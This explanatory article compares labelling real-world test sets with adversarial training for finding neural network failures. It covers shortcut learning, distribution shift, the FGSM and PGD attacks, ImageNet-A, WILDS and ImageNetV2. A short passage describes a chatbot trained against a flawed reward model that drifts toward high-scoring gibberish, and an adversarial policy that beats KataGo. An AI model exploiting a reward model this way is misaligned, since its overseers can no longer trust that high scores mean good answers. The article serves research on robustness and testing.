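# Finding and repairing neural network failures with real-world test sets, compared with adversarial training

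## What real-world test sets and adversarial training are

A real-world test set is a collection of inputs taken from the setting where a neural network is used, or from a very similar one, and labelled with the right answers. Adversarial training means training a network on inputs that the current network gets wrong, which someone has searched for or made by altering other inputs. Both methods address the problem that a network can score well on its usual test and still fail in use. Developers with a real-world test set start with inputs that occur in use and look for the ones the network gets wrong, whereas an adversarial search looks for failures directly and may find inputs that never occur in use.

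### Training and the held-out test

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "stop sign". Developers train it on examples for which they know the correct label y. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the network's answer is from y, and training reduces the average loss through many small changes to θ.

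A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a large network can memorise them. Developers therefore hold some examples back. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the procedure to one trick: the data is split in two, and model builders can do anything they like with the training part, but their models are ranked on the test part. The split is usually random, so both parts follow the same distribution, and the data is called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". A score on such a test is a good estimate of how the network will do on more data from the same source.

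A held-out test set can miss a network's mistake if it shares the pattern that misled the network in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used either shape or position to tell them apart, and it used position. The held-out pictures had the same arrangement, so the network did as well on them as one that used shape would have. The mistake showed up only when the researchers moved the shapes.

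Position is a spurious feature here because it goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Testing on a hospital that contributed no training data can expose this problem, but a random split cannot, because it puts scans from every hospital into both the training and test sets.

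### Deployment distribution, shift and failure gaps

The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs a model receives in use, including how often each kind occurs. Suppose a road-sign classifier receives 1,000,000 images a day from cameras in a fleet of cars, and 2% of them show a sign in fog. Its developers collected photographs over a few mostly clear weeks, trained it on some and held back the rest as a test set. The deployment distribution includes the 2% of images with fog, plus whatever shares show night, snow or half-hidden signs.

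A chatbot's deployment distribution is the stream of its real conversations with users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release safety tests do not represent that stream, and so provide little evidence about how often bad behaviour will occur in it.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, treats data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. Each domain d has its own distribution P(d). The training data follow Σ q(d)·P(d) and the test data follow Σ r(d)·P(d), where q(d) and r(d) are domain d's shares of the training and test data.

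The domains' shares can differ between training and test in two ways. Koh and colleagues call it domain generalization when the test contains domains that are absent from training, as when the cars enter a country whose signs the developers never photographed. They call it subpopulation shift when the training data covers every domain but in the wrong proportions. Some real cases fall between the two, such as when fog makes up 0.1% of the training photographs and 2% of the images in use, so that it is present in training but rare.

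Researchers also distinguish shifts by how the test data was produced. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness. For example, photographs of signs in real fog give a natural shift, while the old clear photographs with fog added by software give a synthetic one. Synthetic fog is easy to produce, the experimenter controls its thickness exactly, and every picture keeps its original label. Researchers therefore often use synthetic shifts as a substitute for natural ones, but *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) points out that it is not well understood when the substitute is a good one.

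A failure gap is a recognisable group of real inputs on which a model fails much more often than it does overall. Suppose the road-sign classifier misreads 1% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones, making 9,800 errors a day in clear weather and 6,000 in fog. Its overall accuracy is still 98.4%, but foggy images account for 38% of the errors despite being only 2% of all images.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and most of the positive X-rays in the test set showed one. The network did well on those and much worse on X-rays of untreated patients, who had no drain and for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. The overall score mostly reflected the patients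 with drains. Breaking results down by age or sex, which *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes as current standard practice, would not necessarily have revealed the problem, since nobody had recorded which X-rays showed a drain.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network classify x + r as l. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. The altered image looked the same as the original to a person. They named such images adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*,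 acknowledges that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published a gradient-based attack on neural networks slightly earlier in 2013.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that simple addition is enough to explain why an invisible change can matter so much. A single unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If every input value moves by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, so with ε and m both at 0.01, the sum rises by 3. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel out.

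Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough. Their fast gradient sign method treats the whole network as if it were linear around x and takes one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL for each pixel value shows whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the loss. The method uses only this sign and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

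The perturbation budget ε is the size of the largest change an attacker may make, and it is meaningful only with a norm, which defines how size is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice for images, size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ₂ norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels and, for example, erase one stroke of a handwritten digit.

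Goodfellow bases the budget on the need for labels, not on what attackers do. Nobody can pay people to label every image that a search might produce, but if the change is small enough, the altered image can safely keep its original label. Goodfellow calls the contest a toy game that is useful for basic research but is not a model of real security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, with the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. That person can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the change can be visible because viewers will put up with it.

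Both works therefore adopt a broad definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that someone has designed to make a model fail. Gilmer and colleagues note that the literature has no consistent definition, and much of it still uses the term only for small changes. Under the broad definition, an adversarial example can be an ordinary photograph. Goodfellow's example is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Physical objects can also be adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's guide to the terminology, includes in its list of well-known cases a stop sign that a vision system classifies as a speed limit sign.

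### The adversarial training objective

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, from a pool that they kept refreshing. They compared this to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice in which developers find the training examples a model gets wrong and give them more weight in the next round. Their search for adversarial examples was too slow for wide use. The one-step method let Goodfellow and colleagues make new adversarial examples against the current version of the network throughout training. They gave equal weight to the loss on altered images and on clean images.

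Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into the form that most later work on images starts from. Ordinary training looks for

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

which is the smallest average loss over the n training examples. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

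The part inside the brackets is an attack that finds, for each image, the change δ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. Training, the part outside the brackets, adjusts θ to lower the average of these worst-case losses. If the bracketed value is small enough for an image, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

No one can compute the maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which is the one-step method repeated with smaller steps. (The name is slightly confusing, since the attack climbs the loss.) It begins at a random point within the budget around x and then repeats

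xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.

An attack on a picture of a stop sign, with pixel values from 0 to 255, might change each value by at most ε = 8 in steps of α = 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for small colour photographs. A pixel with an original value of 120 can then move anywhere between 112 and 128. After a few steps, it might be at 127. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with θ held fixed. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, a brighter pixel means a higher loss, so the step takes it to 129 and the projection pulls it back to 128. If the gradient is negative, the step takes it to 125, which is within the limit. The algorithm changes every other pixel value in the same way at the same time. After seven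 such steps, the training algorithm takes the altered picture, still labelled "stop sign", and updates θ as usual. Each update therefore needs seven extra gradient computations, so adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training.

Danskin's theorem gives some justification for using the altered picture for the update, because it shows that the gradient at the worst δ can be used to lower the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and real training has neither, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments to support the method. The guarantee is weaker in practice because projected gradient descent finds a bad δ that is not provably the worst one, and a better attack may find one it missed. It also covers only changes within the budget, and real fog changes many pixels by far more than 8.

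Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished adversarial training from ordinary data augmentation, in which developers add shifted or otherwise transformed copies of their images because they expect such variations in the test data. Adversarial training uses inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally, chosen because they expose flaws in the network.

### Three things called "adversarial"

An algorithm creates the adversarial examples in the min–max objective by altering existing inputs within a fixed limit. Researchers also use "adversarial" for two quite different kinds of data, and results about one kind may not hold for another.

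Adversarial filtration builds a test set by selecting real, unaltered examples that a model gets wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded large numbers of photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran them through two versions of a common image classifier, ResNet-50. They threw out every photograph that either version classified correctly or for which either gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear, and then chose clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the classifiers left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the researchers picked 80. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images. It does not show how often such images occur, because the filter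 deliberately removed nearly all the easy ones. Which images count as hard also depends on the classifier used for filtering.

In adversarial data collection, people write the inputs. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform where annotators try to write examples that a model will misclassify but another person will not. The second condition keeps nonsensical questions from counting as successes. For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), annotators typed questions about an image, and a model answered each one immediately. They could stop once they had fooled the model, or after at least ten attempts. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected examples in three rounds for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After each round, the researchers set aside a new test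 set and trained a stronger model for the next group of annotators to fool. The examples grew harder and more complex over the three rounds.

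## Why a sample of real inputs and an adversarial search find different failures

Every classifier gets some inputs wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) call the set of these inputs the error set, E. A random sample and an adversarial search measure different properties of this set, so a model can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

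### Failure rate and distance to the nearest error

Let x be an input drawn at random from the deployment distribution. The failure rate in use is

P( x ∈ E )

the chance that the next input is one the model gets wrong. Developers can estimate it by labelling a random sample and counting the errors, without knowing anything about the shape of E. An adversarial search with a perturbation budget ε gives an estimate of

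P( d(x, E) ≤ ε )

where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error. This is the share of inputs that have an error somewhere close by. It can't be smaller than the failure rate, since an input that is already an error is at distance zero, and it can be close to 100% when the failure rate is close to zero.

A successful search proves that a failure exists within the allowed changes. It doesn't measure how often that failure will occur in use, because the search algorithm uses only the model's loss, not the likelihood of the altered input. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding a prompt that triggers a failure in a language model doesn't show how frequent the failure is.

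An unsuccessful search is weak evidence too. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that if a red team (a group of people who search for a system's weaknesses) finds no risk, the risk is not necessarily low.

### Where the two kinds of error lie

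It is hard to tell whether an altered photograph could have occurred naturally. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by using pictures of curves, which a network had to sort by whether the curve crosses itself. A program drew each curve from a short list of numbers, so the researchers could make as many pictures as they liked, compute the true label of each, and change a curve while staying within what the program could draw.

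The researchers trained a network on 66 million pictures of curves drawn by a program, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Its ordinary errors were mostly hard cases. A tiny change to the underlying numbers could change the true label for 53% of the misclassified pictures, compared with 6% of pictures in general. The researchers then searched for small pixel changes that a person would hardly notice, and accuracy fell to 12.86%. This attack worked on easy and hard pictures alike, and nearly all the altered pictures were ones the program could not have drawn. When the researchers limited the search to curves the program could draw, even the most effective attack left accuracy at 94.8%, and the remaining errors tended to be on ambiguous curves.

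This is good evidence that the two methods find different errors, but it comes from an artificial task with almost unlimited training data. Real test sets also contain failures on inputs that people find easy, such as a stop sign in fog that a driver would still clearly recognize.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why an adversarial search succeeds so easily. They used small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. By one standard measure, the real photographs of a class vary along only about 10 dimensions. The researchers then adjusted random noise until an ordinary network assigned it to the class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 dimensions. On this account, almost every photograph is close to an image that the network would confidently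 misclassify. A gradient search can reach those images, which a camera will almost never produce.

### The road-sign classifier in fog

Suppose the fog is thicker than in the earlier example, and the road-sign classifier misreads 40% of foggy images instead of 30%. Of the day's 1,000,000 images, 20,000 are foggy, so the classifier makes 8,000 errors in fog.

The developers draw 10,000 of the day's images at random and have people label them. About 200 show fog, and the classifier gets about 80 of those wrong. It also gets about 98 of the 9,800 clear images wrong. Anyone who looks through these 178 errors, even without suspecting fog in advance, will notice that nearly half are foggy, although fog appears in only 2% of the images.

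Suppose the developers instead take 10,000 clear photographs and search for pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. An ordinarily trained network has almost no resistance to such changes. Salvatore and colleagues tested one that classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% under attack. The search might return nearly 10,000 failures, all of them clear photographs with a faint pattern added.

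Raising the budget enough to allow real fog doesn't solve this. Fog can raise a dark pixel from 30 to 120, and an attacker who can change every pixel by 90 can start to erase or redraw the sign. The original label may then no longer be right, and the search still has no reason to produce fog. Starting from foggy photographs doesn't help much either, because the developers would need to have collected some already. If the attack succeeds on nearly every image, clear or foggy, its success rate also won't show the difference between error rates of 1% and 40%. The developers could instead search over the settings of a fog simulator, but they would first have to think of fog as a possible problem.

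In one of Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training on the results of the pixel search even reduced accuracy in the thickest synthetic fog, from 77% to 44%.

### Errors in random noise

The two kinds of error are related, though. Ford and colleagues argue that we should expect adversarial examples from a model that makes some errors on inputs with random noise added.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose error set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Take an image x that it classifies correctly, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n pixel values. If the classifier gets a share μ of these noisy copies wrong, the distance from x to the nearest error is

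d(x, E) = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.23. The number of pixel values does not appear in this formula, but it does affect how far away the noisy copies are, which is typically σ√n. With 3,072 values, that is 5.54. An error rate of only 1% on random changes of size 5.54 therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer. With only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, so the nearest error would not seem surprisingly close.

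Ford and colleagues checked whether real networks behave like this. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network made 1% errors, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the linear formula's predictions. They also cite a theorem that holds for an error set of any shape. If a model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A model can therefore keep errors further than this from more than half of the noisy copies only by making fewer errors in noise.

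In the slide deck *The Robustness Problem*, Gilmer concludes that an adversarial example is "the nearest error", that any model with a test error above zero has one, and that the distance to it is not a useful measure of robustness. Gilmer would rather researchers study distribution shift.

The noise result connects small adversarial changes to random noise, which is only one of the things that can go wrong with an image. The network that did so badly in synthetic fog had become better at handling noise. Even the connection to noise doesn't always hold. On handwritten digits, Ford and colleagues found that a network trained to resist small changes got 78% right in Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary one. They recommend testing defences on a wide range of corruptions.

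One argument for harder and more diverse test sets is that adversarial examples are a special case of a general problem, in which models rely on spurious features and fail when those features change. Adversarial training may then simply move a model from one set of spurious features to another. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) finds that training on perturbed data increases reliance on a spurious feature in some conditions and reduces it in others. A developer who tests only with gradient attacks would not see these changes.

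Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that image datasets contain patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. Those who share this view accept that small pixel changes are a tiny part of what a model should withstand. They want to know whether a network uses the same features as a person, and small changes are a good way to show that it doesn't. That seems right, and it is a good reason to run adversarial searches in research, but the results still don't provide an estimate of failures in use.

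### What real attackers do

A random sample of past inputs is a poor guide when someone is trying to make the model fail. Gilmer and colleagues take this concern seriously and ask what such a person can actually do. They distinguish five situations:

- The attacker receives a random real input and may make only changes that no person could detect.
- The attacker receives an input and may change it in any way that preserves its content, as when someone tries to get a compromising photograph of a particular person past a social network's filter.
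- The attacker may submit anything that looks like a genuine input, such as a disguised face at an entrance where guards are watching.
- The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email or working malware.
- The attacker may submit anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Gilmer and colleagues found that most of the defence papers they surveyed had studied something close to the undetectable-change case, the only one for which they could not find a compelling real example. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the cars need to cope with missing signs anyway.

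The test-set attack is a simple check in which the attacker submits unaltered natural inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model's error rate is e, this takes 1/e attempts on average, which is 100 for the road-sign classifier in clear weather and two or three in fog. Many published defences against small changes increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. A crude attack that draws a random line across the image typically took six attempts to cause an error in a well-known adversarially trained digit classifier.

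Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissents on part of this. An ordinary test set may not match real conditions either, and for security it matters whether errors are easy to find and repeat, not how much of the input space they fill. The fast gradient sign method produces just one altered image per original, yet on most undefended models that image is very likely to be an error. Goodfellow would weigh the two kinds of error by how often attackers are present. If they supply a share a of the inputs, the overall error rate is

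(1 − a) · (error on ordinary inputs) + a · (error on attacked inputs)

A defence that adds 4 percentage points of error on ordinary inputs and removes 46 on attacked ones is then worth having only if a is above 4/(4 + 46), or 8%. In a real comparison that the paper reproduces, one defended model beat the undefended one only if attackers using a specific method were present at least 7.1% of the time. (This treats all errors as equally costly, which they often aren't.)

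So the objection about real attackers holds for spam filters, malware detectors and chatbots that people try to misuse. It supports searching over what those people can do, which usually includes much more than small pixel changes. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) provides some direct evidence that such searches are worth the effort. It reports that in every case study it examined, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

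### Rare failures, AI optimisers and new situations

Random sampling also often misses rare but severe failures. If the road-sign classifier makes a dangerous error once in a million images, it makes about one a day, but a sample of 10,000 images has only a 1% chance of containing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes this problem for language models, which developers test on far fewer inputs than the models will receive in use. Its method extrapolates from a small test to a larger deployment. When the method used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

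Yang and colleagues combine search with estimation. They alter a copy of a language model so that it produces a chosen failure more often, then sample outputs from the copy. To correct for the alteration, they weight each failing output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The average weight across all samples, counting successful outputs as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. They tested this technique, called importance sampling, on events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where they could best check the results, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

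The objection from rare failures therefore holds, but it isn't a reason to give up on estimating how often failures occur. The method's limits are practical ones. The models in these experiments were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and the method estimates the failure rate for one fixed prompt, not for the mix of prompts that users send. It also requires knowing p(y), which a language model provides for its own outputs but which nobody knows for a given street photograph.

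A different objection is that training one AI system can exploit errors in another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, looks at methods that use one AI system to train or check another. For example, a reward model is a network trained on people's judgements to score a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers that score highly. If the reward model wrongly gives high scores to some kind of gibberish, this training can push the chatbot towards it. That can happen even if the reward model was right about nearly every answer in a random sample collected beforehand, because training changes which answers it has to score.

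FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high when the helper's scores are the training signal, and as low to medium when the helper only audits the finished system. Audits still carry some risk, because a developer whose expensive model fails one will probably adjust the training and try again. These ratings are subjective, but the argument has some experimental support from Go. Researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games using only legal moves. A later version won 76% even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. So a very capable system can still have weaknesses that an optimiser will find.

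This objection is convincing for reward models and any other system that an optimiser can query repeatedly. Fresh samples taken during training help if people recognise the bad answers in time. The objection is weak for the road-sign classifier, because no one is optimising street scenes to fool it.

Finally, there may be no past data to sample. A company about to launch in a new country has no photographs from its own cars there. It can use the most similar real data it can find. Gilmer and colleagues also suggest keeping whole types of image changes out of training, then testing on those to imitate unforeseen changes. Neither approach gives a failure rate for the new country. This objection is sound before launch but gets weaker as real inputs arrive. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the scale and diversity of real use can expose problems that don't appear in development,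 so it makes sense to start sampling as soon as the first cars are on the road.

### Choosing a method by the question

The choice depends on what the developers want to know.

| Question | Method | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail in ordinary use, and on which inputs? | Label a random sample of recent real inputs | A failure rate, and groups of inputs with many errors |
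| Can a determined person make it fail? | Search using whatever that person could do, including submitting unaltered inputs | That a failure is within reach; an unsuccessful search does not rule one out |
| How often does a rare, severe failure occur? | Search for it, then estimate its frequency with importance sampling or a much larger sample | A rough rate |
| Can the model safely train or check another AI system? | Optimise against it, and keep sampling the inputs it receives | Weaknesses that training could exploit |
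| Will it work in a new setting? | Test on the most similar real data and on unfamiliar kinds of change | Likely problems to check after launch |
| Does it use features that people can't see? | Search for small pixel changes | What the network is sensitive to, not how often it fails |

The developers of the road-sign classifier should start with the random sample, because the classifier already makes 8,000 errors a day in fog. If a red team's adversarial search also finds that a certain sticker makes the classifier misread a stop sign, the developers can count how often that sticker appears in the fleet's images.

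## Collecting and labelling a test set that matches real use

To find out how often a model fails in ordinary use, developers label a sample of real inputs. Some of the choices they make can change the score by more than ten percentage points. Much of the evidence about which choices matter comes from ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and WILDS, three collections published in 2019 and 2020.

### Stating the use and listing the inputs

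Developers first write down which inputs the test should represent, which places and period they should come from, and what counts as a right answer. For the road-sign classifier, the inputs might be every sign that the fleet's cameras photograph in Germany over the next year from close enough that the car must act on it. A clear statement settles awkward cases in advance, such as a stop sign printed on the back of a bus. The developers then list the sources of the inputs, such as each camera model and region, and how many images each supplies.

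How a model will be used also determines how to score it. One WILDS dataset has photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by movement. Ecologists care most about rare species, so Koh and colleagues calculate an F1 score for each species and average the scores. F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the model finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are right. Average F1 was 47.0 on cameras used in training and 31.0 on cameras not used in training. Accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, so developers who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

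A mistake in the list of sources usually shows up after launch. For example, a camera model might supply 15% of the images in use but none of the test images because it was left off the list.

### Drawing the sample

The simplest method gives every logged input the same chance of selection. The sample then has roughly the right mix, but few examples of anything rare. If weather records show which road-sign images are foggy, the developers can instead draw 2,000 foggy and 8,000 clear ones and weight the results by how common each kind is in use. With error rates of 40% in fog and 1% in clear weather, the overall rate is

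0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.8%

If they forget the weights, they will count 880 errors in 10,000 images and report 8.8%.

Images also come in batches. A car may photograph the same sign thirty times as it approaches, and developers learn little more from those nearly identical pictures than from one of them. In the camera-trap data, the number of photographs per location runs from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194, so a few busy cameras can dominate the result. Developers can sample signs or cameras first and then take only a few pictures from each. If the score changes a lot when they leave out a single camera or day, the sample has too few independent sources.

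### Consent, privacy and missing groups

Developers can use only the inputs that they have permission to keep, and consent rates usually differ between groups of users. Suppose 20% of a vehicle fleet's images come from the countryside, where 6% show fog, and 80% come from towns, where 1% do, so 2% of all images show fog. If 30% of rural drivers and 60% of urban drivers agree to share their images, the countryside supplies only 11% of the sample, and the share of foggy images drops to 1.6%. Developers can correct this by weighting each image by one divided by the consent rate in its area. The correction assumes that, within an area, drivers who agree and drivers who refuse meet the same conditions, and it can't make up for a group that has no images in the sample.

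Koh and colleagues describe several such gaps. Medical privacy laws often prevent hospitals from sharing data, so very few collections of health records are widely used. Commercial speech-recognition systems make more errors for Black speakers than for White speakers, but some public speech collections have too little variety in accents and backgrounds to study this properly. Others consist of people reading aloud, which is different from ordinary talk. WildChat, a newer public set of chatbot conversations, is also limited because it includes only those that users agreed to share.

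A sample can reflect the decisions of the people who recorded it. Koh and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The records include only people whom the police chose to stop, and among them, Black people were one-fifth as likely as White people to have a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups, and training models specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't reduce the differences. The researchers suspect that the data is noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. A larger sample of the same records would have the same problem.

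### Removing duplicates and training data

A model may get an image right only because it saw the same image in training. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) reported that a popular set of bird photographs overlaps with ImageNet, the best-known collection for training image classifiers, and that this overlap put some published results in doubt. Barbu and colleagues gave each of their test images a red border one pixel wide, which users must remove just before testing. Anyone can then use a reverse image search to check whether a marked image is in a training set.

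Developers who have the training data can search it automatically for exact copies of the test inputs, then check the most similar remaining pairs by eye. This is often impossible when another company trained the model on web data, so it is safer to use inputs recorded after the training data ends. A model that does much better on older inputs than on newer ones of the same kind may have seen the older ones during training, although the inputs may also have changed over time.

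Near-copies are easy to overlook when one recording supplies many examples, as in the hospital dataset in WILDS. The dataset has scans of 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists had marked the tumours where breast cancer had spread to the nodes. Koh and colleagues cut the scans into squares of 96 by 96 pixels and labelled each by whether its central 32 by 32 pixels contained any tumour. Each square starts 32 pixels after the previous one, so neighbouring squares overlap, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

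### Testing on a new hospital

Koh and colleagues divided the data by hospital. Three hospitals supplied 302,436 squares for training. A fourth supplied 34,904 for choosing between versions of the model, and the fifth supplied 85,054 for the final test. The researchers also held back 33,560 squares from the training slides for comparison.

Over ten training runs, the network correctly classified an average of 93.2% of squares from the training slides, 84.9% from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, even though the runs differed only in their random starting points. Choosing the version that did best on the training slides raised accuracy on those slides to 98.7% but lowered it to 65.8% at the fifth hospital. Developers who tested only on familiar hospitals would therefore have preferred a model that was less accurate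 at the fifth.

Much of the accuracy gap on the fifth hospital's slides arose because the model had not trained on any slides from that hospital. To check whether the slides were just harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Earlier research suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

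This is good evidence that developers should test on data from new hospitals, but 70.3% is not an estimate of accuracy at a typical one. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive. They also balanced the data so that half the squares showed tumour, which is far from the usual proportion. WILDS includes only shifts that caused large drops in performance. They left out a driving dataset, for example, because recognising objects in new locations caused no appreciable drop. WILDS therefore can't be used to estimate how often a change of setting lowers performance.

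### Labelling and checking the labels

Developers have to decide who labels the test set, which labels are available and what labellers should do when they are unsure. ImageNet gives each photograph one of 1,000 labels, although a picture of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. If the label is "monitor", a model that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) started with labels proposed by several models. If every model agreed with an image's original label, the researchers kept it, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 images to check. Five people judged each of these images, with up to eight proposed labels at a time. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise. Skipping the other images halves the work, but a wrong original label stays if every model agrees with it.

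When an image can have several right answers, developers also need a scoring rule. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) discarded problematic images, accepted any answer that reviewers marked as correct or unclear, and averaged accuracy over classes. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) also merged classes that overlapped or included one another, so that the remaining errors were more likely to be real.

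Annotators also make mistakes, and some pay little attention. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which about a third of unscreened online workers failed an attention test, compared with under 3% of workers who had a good record on earlier tasks. Developers can catch careless annotators by mixing in images with known answers. Frequent disagreement among annotators is another warning sign, as are model "errors" that turn out to be correct when someone rechecks them.

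### ImageNetV2 and the dispute over its drop

A carefully labelled test set can still be easier or harder than real use. The ImageNet team collected candidate photographs from sites such as Flickr and showed each one to several workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They kept a photograph only if a convincing majority said it matched its label.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated this process in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to see whether models would do equally well on new photographs. They took images uploaded to Flickr in about the same period, showed workers grids of 48 candidates for one class, and asked them to select the images that belonged to that class. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it.

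Each grid also included some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure how often workers selected them. For each class, the researchers then chose ten new photographs with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals, and removed incorrect ones by hand. The finished set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

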